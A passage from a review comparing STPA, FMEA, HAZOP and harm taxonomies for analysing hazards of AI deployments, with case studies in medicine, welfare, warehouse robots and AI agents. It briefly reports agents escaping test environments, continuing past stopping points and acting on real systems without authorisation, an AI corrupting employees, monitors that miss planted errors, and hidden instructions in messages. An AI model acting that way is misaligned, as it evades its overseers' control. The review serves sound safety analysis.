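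A general taxonomy can also prompt a team to consider slow harms. In the scenarios of La Malfa and colleagues, "capability erosion" was the second most common category, at 21%, and nearly all of it arose where an agent assisted a worker without replacing her. Most of these scenarios described people who gradually stop questioning what the agent produces. GPT-4o mini wrote the scenarios, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens. Each of the clinic's analyses treated the nurse's skill as fixed, but this category would lead the team to ask whether its nurses will still be able to judge urgency on their own after two years of reading drafts.

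Another advantage of a list over the procedures is that it does not depend on a diagram. Both groups in the warfarin trial missed the problem of communication with family doctors because it lay outside their diagram, whereas a taxonomy includes "privacy" whatever a team has drawn. This advantage applies only to harms general enough to have a heading, and no list of AI harms would have included letters to family doctors about warfarin.

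A small organisation without a safety engineer may have to choose between using a taxonomy and doing no hazard analysis at all. This argument for taxonomies would be stronger if more authors wrote them for people like the clinic's manager. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) criticises the Repository for concentrating on model developers and often overlooking what smaller deployers need to reduce risks.

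### A taxonomy that assessors have to complete

An organisation can also use a taxonomy to begin a structured analysis. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method. Probabilistic risk assessment comes from nuclear power and aerospace. Analysts identify sequences of events that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and estimate how likely and severe each one is.

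In the version for AI, assessors start from a taxonomy with five levels. The top level covers four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (the inputs, connections and surroundings that let it act), and the parts of society it could affect. The lower levels become more specific, down to individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues give some hazards as examples but require assessors to add others that suit the system and the scope of its use. They suggest drawing on specialist lists, incident databases and the AI Risk Repository, and consulting experts and the people affected.

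Assessors then examine the system in three ways. First, they take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. Second, they look separately for harm from what the system does well and from what it does badly. Third, they consider how hazards from different aspects could combine. For each hazard, they trace the steps from the system to the people harmed, rate likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record their reasons.

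At the clinic, an assessor might begin with the affordance "access to patient records". The taxonomy includes the general idea that a model can act on incomplete information, but the assessor has to add the specific case of the hospital's letter arriving a day late. The question about things the system does well, which has no counterpart in FMEA, would be especially useful here because fluent drafts are a success for the model's developers but also give the nurse a reason to read less carefully.

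Wisakanto and colleagues still deliberately favour breadth over depth. They designed the method for general-purpose AI and for threats to society as a whole, and they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This suits a regulator who wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. But the clinic already knows roughly what its question is and needs a good answer. Its team could narrow the scope at the start, but most of the taxonomy's upper levels would then be irrelevant.

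Support for the method comes largely from its record in other industries, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with AI is imperfect. Nuclear engineers have failure data and can divide a plant into parts with known failure rates. Assessors of AI can do neither, so their likelihood bands rest largely on judgment, much like the occurrence scores in FMEA. The hybrid does divide the work clearly, since assessors use the list for reminders and have to provide the context themselves.

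### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published study in which one team applied STPA, HAZOP or FMEA to an AI deployment while another assessed the same deployment with a harm taxonomy. *From Silos to Systems* describes the empirical work on system-level hazard analysis for AI as surprisingly minimal, and its own contribution is a guide to applying STPA. Claims that these procedures find more than taxonomies do, or that taxonomies do just as well for less money, therefore rest on indirect evidence.

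The workplace study could be adapted into such a test. La Malfa and colleagues gave workers a job, a task and a risk, and asked for a category. Researchers could instead take a recorded incident, give three groups only the job, the task and a description of the agent, and ask what could go wrong. One group would also get a taxonomy, another an STPA guide, and the third neither. Researchers would then compare the share of each group that described the incident in enough detail for someone to have prevented it. Without the third group, a good result for either method might only reflect what sensible people notice anyway.

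## STPA case studies in medicine, public services and workplaces

The most detailed evidence about STPA and AI comes from case studies, in which analysts apply the method to one system and rarely try another for comparison. Readers therefore have to ask where the analysts got their information, how many of the findings could have come from a general harm taxonomy, and whether anyone compared the findings with later events.

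### Three systems and the PHASE guideline

For *From Silos to Systems*, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon applied STPA to three AI systems in 2022 and 2023. The first is a Dutch model that warns doctors when a preterm infant may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before they have reason to suspect it. The second, under development in Canada, adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes without anyone approving each dose. The third case covers text-to-image models, which some artists use to draft storyboards for videos. The researchers used their experience to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety.

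The case studies drew on far more information about some of these systems than others. For the sepsis warning, Rismani had one preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin system, Rismani met every month with two researchers, one of whom had developed dosing algorithms. The storyboarding case used eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people, including model developers and artists.

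The first step of STPA produced 14 losses, which the researchers sorted into three types:

| System | Safety | Performance | Social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Death or injury of an infant | Lost time; damage to the doctor's reputation | Lost privacy |
| Insulin dosing | Death or injury of a patient | Lost efficiency; lost money | Less comfort and autonomy |
| Storyboarding | None | Lost efficiency, quality and reputation | Lost creativity, diversity and accessibility |

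Only two of the 14 losses involve death or injury. To identify the others, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend using existing harm taxonomies, including Weidinger's and Shelby's, along with industry regulations and research with the people affected. Rismani and Moon helped write Shelby's taxonomy. The researchers also needed this literature to identify hazards.

This makes the choice between STPA and a taxonomy less stark, because a taxonomy can supply the outcomes to prevent and the later steps of STPA can trace how a particular system might produce them. But the breadth of these loss lists is not evidence for STPA, because much of it came from elsewhere. Even with the taxonomies available, the researchers described the storyboarding losses mostly from the point of view of people who use the tools or watch the videos. None of the six losses covers artists whose pictures went into the training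 data, although "intellectual property" is one of the twelve risks on NIST's list.

### Nine diagrams and a missing line

The researchers drew three control diagrams for each of the three systems because different people are in control at different stages. While a hospital prepares data for the sepsis model, for example, the controllers are the teams that collect and process the data and the manager of the hospital's database. Once the model is in use, the diagram depends on the hospital's rules. A warning is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it, but if they are required to use it, the software constrains them and belongs above them in the diagram. A general harm taxonomy would have the same entries under either rule.

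Rismani, Dobbe and Moon identified three kinds of unsafe control action:

- Malfunctions were the most common. An insulin pump might be unable to release enough insulin when the patient needs it.
- Poor design decisions and misuse included a badly chosen threshold on a filter for harmful images.
- Failures of communication included developers who receive the wrong safety requirements, or who have no time to meet the right ones before launch.

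In the most useful example, the data team might train the sepsis model on clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. If, for instance, nurses take blood more often from infants a doctor is worried about, the model could learn that frequent blood tests predict sepsis, score well on past records, and then warn doctors about infants they were already watching. A general list would put this under "lack of capability or robustness", which gives nobody a reason to check the blood tests. Data scientists call this problem leakage, and a careful one might have looked for it without STPA.

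Feedback between teams was missing in all three cases. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected at another time, and they have no regular way to tell that group about problems. In the storyboarding case, an analyst responsible for ethical risks gives safety requirements to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientists. The data scientists do not report back to the analyst, so the analyst cannot tell whether anyone has met the requirements. The researchers suggest that the company may need a formal approval step for data quality.

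NIST's list has a heading for "value chain and component integration", but a company could read it and still not notice that its own analyst gets no feedback. STPA does seem to help here, because anyone who draws a control action in the diagram has to ask what feedback comes back. The interviews also helped, since they covered people along the whole development process. An earlier study of text-to-image models, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), also suggests that this wider view matters as much as the method. It used both FMEA and STPA, and reports that the two frameworks uncovered social and ethical risks in the way models, users and development teams interact.

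Rismani, Dobbe and Moon checked their results against published research and with experts on each subject. They could not compare the results with accidents involving the sepsis and insulin systems, which were still in development. Four graduate students tried a draft of PHASE, and their comments led to clearer wording, but the trial did not measure how many hazards a newcomer would find. The researchers also argue that the diagrams help analysts keep up with a system that changes, as the insulin algorithm does when it adapts to a patient, but they do not report repeating the analysis after such a change.

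### A doctor, a screen and a warning

A more recent medical case is much narrower and more detailed. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) examined only the interaction between a clinician and software that diagnoses disease from medical images, leaving out faults in the data, the model and the imaging equipment. From five control actions, such as "clinician verifies the diagnosis", they derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the software's explanation is technically correct, but the clinician misreads it because it does not match the way she thinks about the case.

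Their hazards include a clinician who relies too heavily on the software and one who is biased against it. Both would appear in a general harm taxonomy. Leveson and Thomas would probably say that these are causes of a hazard, such as a patient with cancer going untreated, and that the analysis names them too early.

Hagiwara and colleagues went further than most by building a prototype screen from their findings. One of its safeguards compares methods of explaining the model's diagnosis. Two of these methods mark the parts of a skin image that influenced the result, and if they mark different parts, the software can warn the clinician to take a second look. They tried this comparison on 40 images of moles and melanomas, using an old image classifier.

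The results give reason to doubt the safeguard. Overlap between the marked areas could range from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated 0.4 or less as low. The average was 0.13, with a variance of 0.01, so nearly every image would trigger a warning, and a clinician who sees it that often will probably stop reading it. The researchers illustrate the warning's value with an unusual mole that the model confidently labels a melanoma. The overlap of 0.363 prompts the clinician to check further, but it is well above the average for these images. Comparing explanations based on medical concepts gave higher agreement (0.70 on a different measure) and might make a more selective warning.

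None of this shows that the STPA was wrong. Clinicians may well misread explanations, and the requirement to help them is sensible. But the experiment tested a proposed remedy on stored images without clinicians, though the researchers plan to test the screen with clinicians later. They also did not report whether low agreement was associated with wrong diagnoses.

### Complaints about a Dutch benefits tool

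The closest published case to the invented benefits office comes from a Dutch city, where caseworkers use a program called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written rules to a claimant's data and gives the caseworker a recommendation. Its output is easier to predict than a language model's because it does not learn its behaviour from examples.

The city describes Avola in its algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines what the register leaves out. The researchers worked with four city employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates disputes between residents and the city, and two from civil society organisations. Six of the eight each marked up a draft map of the system in a three-hour workshop. The researchers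 combined the six maps into one and did the rest of the STPA themselves. No caseworkers, claimants or developers took part.

Each group added different parts to the map. City staff added the politicians above the system, who approve both Avola and the register. Civil society participants added ways to complain, including the courts and the data protection authority. The ombudsman's staff added counsellors and organisations that support young people. A team from only one of these groups would have produced a noticeably less complete map.

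The researchers then wrote four loss scenarios, which together follow one claimant through the system:

- Her official record is out of date, so Avola wrongly recommends a refusal. The caseworker accepts it because he believes the software simply applies the law. If he disagreed, he might have to write a justification for the quality assurance staff.
- She complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for her case. If nobody adds up such complaints, nobody will notice a pattern or ask the developer for a correction.
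- She turns to the ombudsman. The city's assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights mentions "legal tests" but does not describe them, so the ombudsman cannot judge whether they were adequate.
- A civil society group considers going to court. It needs evidence of errors, but the same assessment describes them as "so marginal that no number can be attached".

A general harm taxonomy would probably have listed "overreliance" and "lack of transparency". It would not have shown that a complaint can go back to the person whose decision caused it, or that the city has no error figures. These two findings are specific enough that the city could act on them by counting errors and sending complaints to someone else.

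de Troya and colleagues write that they could not have seen these hazards from the register alone. That is a comparison between more information and less. The researchers had interviews and the unpublished rights assessment as well as the register, and they might have noticed the absence of error figures just by reading the assessment. It was an employee of the ombudsman's office who raised the problem of out-of-date records. The workshop gave her an occasion to mention it, though an ordinary interview might have done the same.

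The ombudsman's staff also had doubts about the diagram. One remarked that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it, and another said that diagramming was a completely different way of thinking from their own work. The staff also added less to the diagram than the other groups did. These reactions, from people whose job is to deal with relationships between people, support the objection that control diagrams fit such relationships badly.

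The scenarios are hypothetical. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment and point out that the developer may test Avola more rigorously than the city's documents suggest. To check the first scenario, the city could count how many refusals it later reversed and how many of those began with outdated data, using records it may already have.

### Language models that answer from documents

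The benefits office's chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which software retrieves relevant passages from a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The US defence sector has been interested in this design for some time because a single military planning order can exceed 100 pages.

In a 2024 talk, *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, David Schulker of Carnegie Mellon University applied STPA to a proposed system that would answer questions about such orders. He listed 17 unsafe control actions, including "LLM provides non-factual response" and "Human does not provide oversight of system outputs". The entries leave out the context that makes each action dangerous. Almost nothing in the analysis is specific to military orders except the loss, a planning decision based on faulty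 information, so the benefits office could use all 17 entries unchanged.

Schulker used the list of unsafe control actions differently, to help developers choose among the many published tests for language models. He compared groups of test measures with the list. Some groups had no bearing on the losses, so the developers could leave them out. None of the groups covered security problems such as access by unauthorised people, but that was in early 2024 and the gap may have narrowed since. A general list of harms would be harder to use in this way, because it does not connect a test to an outcome that the organisation wants to prevent.

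A later project addressed how to come up with the entries. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, was helping the Department of Defense decide how to test systems of this type. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) reports that even experts in AI and in the work concerned find it very difficult and slow to produce a reasonably complete set of hazards from a "blank page". Long lists also soon became repetitive and overwhelmed the managers and users who had to set priorities.

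They started from hazards that others had already written down, in NIST's list, MITRE's own risk protocol and the study of 499 incidents by Li and colleagues. They arranged these along a simple sequence: a user enters a question, the system produces an answer, the user acts on it, and harm may follow. This is their reference model, which they can reuse for each new system. It leads to six standard scenarios. To show how a team would rank them, they rated each for a fictional tool that helps intelligence analysts:

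| Scenario | Technical risk | Effect on the work | Suggested tests without users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices a poor answer | High | High | Benchmarks; scores for retrieval and answers |
| User cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High | None |
| User relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Deliberate attacks; benchmarks |
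| User puts the system to an unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | Deliberate attempts at misuse |
| Harmless question brings unacceptable content | Low | Low | Deliberate probing; benchmarks |

For two of the six scenarios, Charnetzki and Pomales suggest only tests that involve users, so an organisation could not assess either scenario by benchmarking its model alone.

The reference model is close to a taxonomy, but it is short, covers a single type of system, and lists its entries in the order in which things go wrong. Teams add local detail by answering questions attached to each scenario. For the scenario in which nobody notices poor answers, one question is how users will judge whether an answer is good enough. At the benefits office, the team would have to reply that claimants cannot judge, which leads almost directly to the man who gives up his claim. None of the questions covers deadlines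 or appeals, so the team would still have to think of those.

This approach could save a lot of work if most systems of this type fail in similar ways. But a team that starts with six ready-made scenarios may not look for more, so every team could overlook the same ones. Charnetzki and Pomales were still piloting the method when they wrote, and they report no results from a real system.

### Managers' reports and warehouse robots

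STPA has also produced findings about workplaces where an AI system depends on work that employees do beforehand. At the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises on space programmes, managers write weekly reports about their customers. The company used two language models to search these reports for problems that several customers shared, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base. One model picked out passages with a negative tone. The other compared these passages across customers and flagged close matches for people to review.

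Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, analysed this system for the company. They identified the hazard that managers leave bad news out of the reports, in which case the models could miss the problem even if they worked perfectly. As a safeguard, they proposed that the chief engineer's office issue guidance and track who reports negative items and how many. A taxonomy of AI harms is unlikely to include this hazard, because it is a weakness in the organisation that carries over to the software.

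The same analysis shows how a template can inflate a list of loss scenarios. Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures and report 155 loss scenarios and more than 100 safeguards. They wrote 39 of the scenarios by listing three for each control structure, so the template determined that number. The subtotals for one group of scenarios add up to 83, but the stated total is 69. Some scenarios may belong to two categories, but a reader cannot tell how many separate problems there are.

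Amazon's proposal for warehouse robots concerns machinery closer to the kind for which engineers developed STPA. Negri (2026), head of Amazon's robotics safety centre, presented it at an MIT workshop in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*. The robots carry goods among workers at up to two metres a second and use AI to interpret data from lasers and cameras. Negri assumed a basic design without extra safeguards and identified three losses: injury or death, damage to property, and downtime. He then derived nine unsafe control actions, nine selected causal scenarios and eight safety requirements.

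Several of the scenarios can occur without any component failing. In one, a warehouse runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the delay before a robot responds grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, the robot then travels about 36 centimetres before responding, instead of about 4. In another, the robot fails to recognise staff as people because they wear yellow vests that were missing from its training data. In a third, a gradual change in the lighting lowers the accuracy of the robot's perception from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. A general harm taxonomy would cover the last two under "lack of robustness", but only someone who knew the warehouse would think of the vests or the lighting.

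Negri proposes a "runtime safety supervisor", software that checks for unfamiliar conditions, slow responses and failing sensors while the robots work. It can slow a robot down as well as stop it. It also sends the human operator current information, whereas the basic design provides only periodic logs.

Negri links each requirement to the actions it should prevent, which makes gaps much easier for an outsider to find than an unstructured list of hazards would. There appears to be one gap in the rules for slowing down. An early constraint requires a robot to slow to one metre a second when a person is within two metres, and the analysis lists a failure to slow down near a person as an unsafe control action. But the requirement meant to prevent that failure applies only when the supervisor detects unfamiliar input, gradual drift or a failing sensor. None of the eight requirements would make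 a robot with healthy sensors slow down for a nearby person, although one would make it stop when someone is within braking distance. Amazon may have covered this elsewhere.

The losses are narrower than those in PHASE. Cameras that track people in a warehouse all day could also be used to monitor how fast they work, and robots can set a pace that wears workers out. Most taxonomies have headings for privacy and for effects on workers, so a quick look at one would have been enough to identify both concerns.

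### Findings that recur and findings that belong to one place

Overreliance comes up in nearly every case where a person acts on the output, whether a doctor, caseworker or intelligence analyst, and it is on most general lists of harms. An organisation probably does not need a new STPA to learn that its staff may trust the software too much, so MITRE's decision to write this down once and reuse it makes sense. The reasons for overreliance vary, however. A caseworker may accept a recommendation because disagreeing means paperwork, while a clinician may accept one because the explanation looks convincing. Training might help the clinician but would not reduce the caseworker's paperwork.

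Missing feedback also recurs, and general lists handle it less well. Data scientists had no way to report back to the analyst, complaints might never reach Avola's developer, and the robots' operator saw only periodic logs. These gaps are probably the best evidence in the case studies for STPA itself. But STPA always prompts the analyst to look for missing feedback, and few organisations have perfect information flow, so an analyst will nearly always find some. It is seldom clear from the published cases which gaps would lead to harm.

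The findings about the blood tests, the caseworker's justification, the silent managers and the yellow vests depend most on the use context. Each requires a fact about one workplace that no general list could contain, although the blood tests are only an illustration and the sepsis team would need to find the real equivalent. STPA gives people a reason to bring up such facts, but it cannot supply them. Where the analysts had little contact with a real workplace, as with the planning orders and the fictional intelligence tool, their entries were nearly as general as a taxonomy's. This is weak evidence, since the cases differ in many other ways, but it suggests that an organisation with a small budget should spend it on talking to staff before making a longer table.

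### Who checked the results

None of these publications compares its hazards with a record of what later went wrong. In several cases there was nothing to compare, because the system was not yet in use:

| Case | State of the system | Reported check |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | In development | Published research and experts |
| Insulin dosing | In development | Published research and experts |
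| Storyboarding | In use | Published research and experts |
| Diagnosis from images | Prototype screen | One safeguard tried on 40 images |
| Avola | In use | None against complaints or reversed decisions |
| Planning orders | Proposed | None |
| Intelligence tool | Fictional | None |
| Managers' reports | Company's own system | None |
| Warehouse robots | Proposed design | Simulation under way, pilots not yet scheduled |

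In every case, the people who applied STPA also judged how well it had worked, and they were nearly always satisfied. Crombie and Byrne write that their analysis "proved" the usefulness of STPA for their company's guidelines. Negri concludes that the new design satisfies all eight requirements, although he lists the simulation as unfinished in the same presentation. He also says that traditional FMEA could hardly have captured two of the unsafe control actions, but he reports no FMEA of the robots. One of these actions is a confident but wrong classification, which an FMEA team could easily enter as a failure mode of the perception software. The Avola study is a partial exception, because de Troya and colleagues published the ombudsman staff's criticism of the method.

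Self-assessment is a particular problem for claims of completeness, which a second team can judge better. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, but in the same sentence they say their reasoning covers the full space of relevant interaction failures. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) reports an exercise in which a second team produced 21 scenarios, 52% of which the team using STPA had not anticipated.

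Amazon's planned pilots could provide a check that the other cases lack. The company intends to run ten robots for 30 days and then 120 for six months. It has already written nine scenarios, so it could record every near miss and count how many match one of them. The near misses that match none would be more valuable, because they would show what the analysts had left out.

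## Published uses of FMEA and HAZOP on AI

People who apply FMEA or HAZOP to AI first have to choose what to divide into parts, and this choice largely determines which hazards they find. Some have divided users into groups, while others have divided the work of building a model, the layers inside it, or the argument that it is safe.

Few uses of FMEA or HAZOP on AI have been published so far. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) recommend HAZOP and a form of FMEA for systems built on language models, but do not apply either. They list FMEA among methods that are uncommon or new in AI.

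### Fairness and internal audits

In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems. They borrowed FMEA from older industries as one part of the audit and illustrated the procedure with an invented consulting company.

Li and Chignell (2022), in *FMEA-AI*, modified FMEA to assess the fairness of AI systems. Existing impact assessments mostly gave regulators one overall risk level for a system, which does not help a company find the component that treats people unfairly. In the modified method, analysts examine each failure mode separately and identify the user groups it affects. Li and Chignell define fairness as the proportional satisfaction of claims, meaning that people with equally strong claims should have them met equally well.

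At the clinic, two patients with the same signs of a blood clot have equally strong claims to urgent advice. If the drafts omit that advice more often for patients who write poor English, the team could enter the omission in two rows, one for those patients and one for everyone else, with a higher occurrence score in the first. A single row with an average score would hide the difference. Someone still has to decide how strong each claim is, though, and at the benefits office that is often what people dispute.

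The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends FMEA as a way to find ethical risks before late-stage testing. It also warns that the results depend on experts' knowledge and that FMEA, which works upwards from the parts, cannot detect complex ethical failures of the whole system. This last claim is probably too strong, since a team can list people's tasks, such as a nurse's, among the parts.

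*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) follows each hazard through an organisation's whole process. Analysts rate its impact and likelihood, then discuss differences until they agree. Remedies can include human review of high-impact decisions as well as changes to the model's prompt. This approach covers much more of the use context, but agreement within one team is weak evidence that its ratings are right, as the two hospital teams' conflicting FMEA scores suggest.

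### Model building as a production line

Car manufacturers use process FMEA to find out what could go wrong at each step of production. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, treat the building of a machine learning model as a process of this kind. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving vehicle company. They divide the work into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment, and provide a table with failure modes, causes and good practices already filled in. One row, set out vertically, looks like this:

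| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model |
| Good practice | Standard procedures for cleaning data |
| Effect on the larger system or customer | For the team to fill in |
| Severity, occurrence and detection | For the team to fill in |

No evidence supports the row's scores, because it has none. Schmitt and colleagues leave a demonstration of the method's benefits to later work.

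The ready-made entries would be the same for a truck and a hospital, and the team has to add the use context in the cells it fills in. Schmitt and colleagues describe 37 potential failures across the 11 steps. Only one mentions users, whose feedback developers might ignore. None closely matches the clinic's late hospital letter. Several entries on late data refer to training data that goes out of date, for example when the seasons change.

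Some entries are useful, such as the advice not to let a model keep learning after deployment, because nobody will have tested what it learns. Others pair a failure with a practice that would not prevent it. For example, the practice listed for inadequate feature engineering (a poor choice of the quantities a model learns from) is to document all changes to the data, which would only help someone trace the mistake later.

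Schmitt and colleagues noticed that their failure modes fell into three groups: problems with data, limitations of the model, and limitations of deployment, such as poor integration with other software. The table therefore suits the company that builds the clinic's model, but the clinic could use little of it because it never sees the training data.

A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. This is a sensible correction, because somebody decides what the system is for before the team requests data. The follow-up also adds a step for constructing the correct answers or rewards used in training. Its scoring scales are designed for machine learning, because the usual ones had proved ambiguous. It illustrates the new steps with self-driving vehicles and humanoid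 robots, but the examples are the developers' own.

### Agents, tools and groups of models

A more recent table covers AI agents, which plan and take actions with software tools. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, call their version AI-FMEA and sort failures into four levels. They illustrate the levels with recent security tests in which agents affected real systems outside the test:

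- Technical component: the agent finds an unintended route out of the test environment.
- Operational loop: it carries on after it should have stopped.
- Conduct: it affects real systems without authorisation.
- Network and governance: the people running the test have too little oversight of it.

The table has 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, warning signs and controls. The row on unsound reasoning includes a mismatch between an agent's plan and its actions. The row on tool failures lists time-outs and changed interfaces as causes, and a sudden rise in errors as a warning sign. In the row on information loss between agents, one agent summarises its findings for the next and leaves out a critical fact. The suggested controls are to pass on the source text and to use fewer handovers.

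These are real additions, since nobody would think of them from reading a 1980 military procedure or a table about training data. But AI-FMEA has no severity, occurrence or detection scores, and the paper doesn't use the table in any of its three case studies, which cover self-driving cars, an image classifier under attack, and errors that spread through a simulated perception system. Pan and colleagues conclude that researchers need better measurements more than "another taxonomy", and that criticism fairly applies to their own table too.

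Pan and colleagues' best example of a hazard from the use context is not in their table. In the example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part appears to have failed. A team could probably enter the outdated document under an existing row, but no row covers the technician's reasons for trusting it. Pan and colleagues write that excessive trust in automation and unclear escalation rules affect whether anyone catches a technical failure, but their table includes people mostly as a way to control the machine's failures and has no row for people's own mistakes.

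### What could support a score

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a simplified clinical process with AI support and ties its occurrence and detection scales to probabilities. The lowest occurrence score means that a failure happens in less than one in 10,000 cases, and the highest means more than 5% of cases. The detection scale runs from less than one undetected failure in 10,000 to more than one in five. This makes the scores more meaningful, because a hospital could compare its guesses with its records. The scores in the example are still judgments, and the paper acknowledges that assessments based on data would be preferable. It lists three causes of a wrong prediction: a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input. These don't cover a doctor misreading a correct prediction.

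Failure records can mislead if they omit the number of opportunities to fail. Pan and colleagues compare "disengagements", occasions when a test car left autonomous mode, on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo reported 224 and Zoox 58. But Waymo drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, while Zoox's was about seven times higher, at 0.593. A team that scored occurrence from the raw counts would have put the two companies in the wrong order.

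The clinic could calculate a rate from the number of drafts and the number of mistakes its nurses correct. This would be much better than a guess, but it would leave out any mistakes the nurses missed.

FMEA's severity ratings can also help people decide which problems in a running system to look at first. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested this on an early-stage agent system for checking company accounts, using 220 runs on artificial documents. Fixed rules sent 243 findings rated "critical" to a person and left 10,210 rated "marginal" to automatic tracking, which would save reviewers a great deal of time. However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. The test therefore does not show that an important accounting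 error would reach a person.

### An underwater vehicle at three levels

HAZOP needs a stated intent, which is a problem for machine learning because training produces much of a model's behaviour without anyone specifying it. Qi and colleagues try to solve this with HILLS, a version of HAZOP applied to a system at three levels. The system level covers users, hardware and the flow of data. The lifecycle level covers building the model, including tasks such as labelling images and choosing settings. The inner level covers the model's layers. In a model with up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger model, the team groups layers into blocks.

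They give some old guide words new meanings. "More" and "less" refer to amounts of data instead of amounts of liquid, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also add five guide words:

| New guide word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Wrong | A setting or data value is wrong |
| Invalid | Data is invalid and may conflict with another component |
| Incomplete | A data value is incomplete |
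| Perturbed | An outside attacker has altered the data |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data |

"Perturbed" is probably the most valuable addition, because the traditional guide words do not prompt a team to think about attackers. The clinic could use it to consider a message with hidden instructions for the model.

The case study is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers itself in. A camera sends images to an object detection model, and the vehicle plans its route from the result. At the system level, "no action" leads to the hazard of an erratic course because the current carries the vehicle away. One cause is a missing camera signal, and one remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. At the lifecycle level, "wrong label" leads to poor accuracy because people have mislabelled images. At the inner level, unsuitable settings make the model extract the wrong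 features from an image.

Qi and colleagues call problems at the two lower levels "latent hazards", because they can cause harm only through the rest of the system. In STPA's terms, they are causes. To connect the levels, Qi and colleagues look for matching guide words, so "no localisation" at the lifecycle level may explain "no action" by the vehicle. They admit that the choice of guide words is quite subjective and that matching works only in the ideal case where analysts use identical words. They also sketch a way to link causes by probability, but the probabilities in their example are illustrative. They report no ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle, so it is hard to tell what the extra levels added.

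Most of the findings printed in the paper are defects in data or in the model. "User" is one of the nodes, but the paper's sample of system-level results covers only data transmission. The inner-level remedies include adding layers and choosing a more suitable learning rate, which is general advice for improving a model and has little to do with docking. The inner level would also be hard to apply to the clinic's language model. Nobody can say what most of its layers are meant to do, so the team would have no intended behaviour to check them against.

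Some of the same researchers also connect HAZOP to the use context in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021). They combine an extended HAZOP with fault trees to turn a safety target for a whole vehicle into a numerical requirement for its model. They then estimate the probability that the model misclassifies a random input, weighting each kind of input by how often it occurs in actual use. A model that meets its requirement in one place can therefore fail to meet it in another. This method works for a classifier, whose answers are right or wrong, but it would be much harder to apply to drafts on which two competent nurses disagree.

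### Guide words for the person who decides

Guide words can also test whether the person who approves a system understands it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that managers approve safety documents they have not understood, especially now that AI can write convincing ones. In one of their proposed tests, the decision-maker has 90 minutes, without automated help, to examine a description of the system and its surroundings using six guide words: "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". She passes if an expert judges at least two of her objections credible and not already on record.

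At the clinic, the manager might apply "assumed" to the statement that a nurse reads every draft. She would then have to ask what supports that statement on a day when 40 messages are waiting.

Barrett and colleagues devised this test but have not tried it. They spent 12 weeks applying other parts of their method to an invented robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent. Many useful surprises came from comparing the company's safety argument with British guidance on human insiders. For example, the argument had left out the possibility that an AI might corrupt employees or help an outsider gain access to the company's systems. These findings support borrowing ideas from another field, but are not evidence that the guide words work. A trial of the guide words would need a second group of managers who had the same 90 minutes but no guide words.

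### OpenAI's analysis of code-writing models

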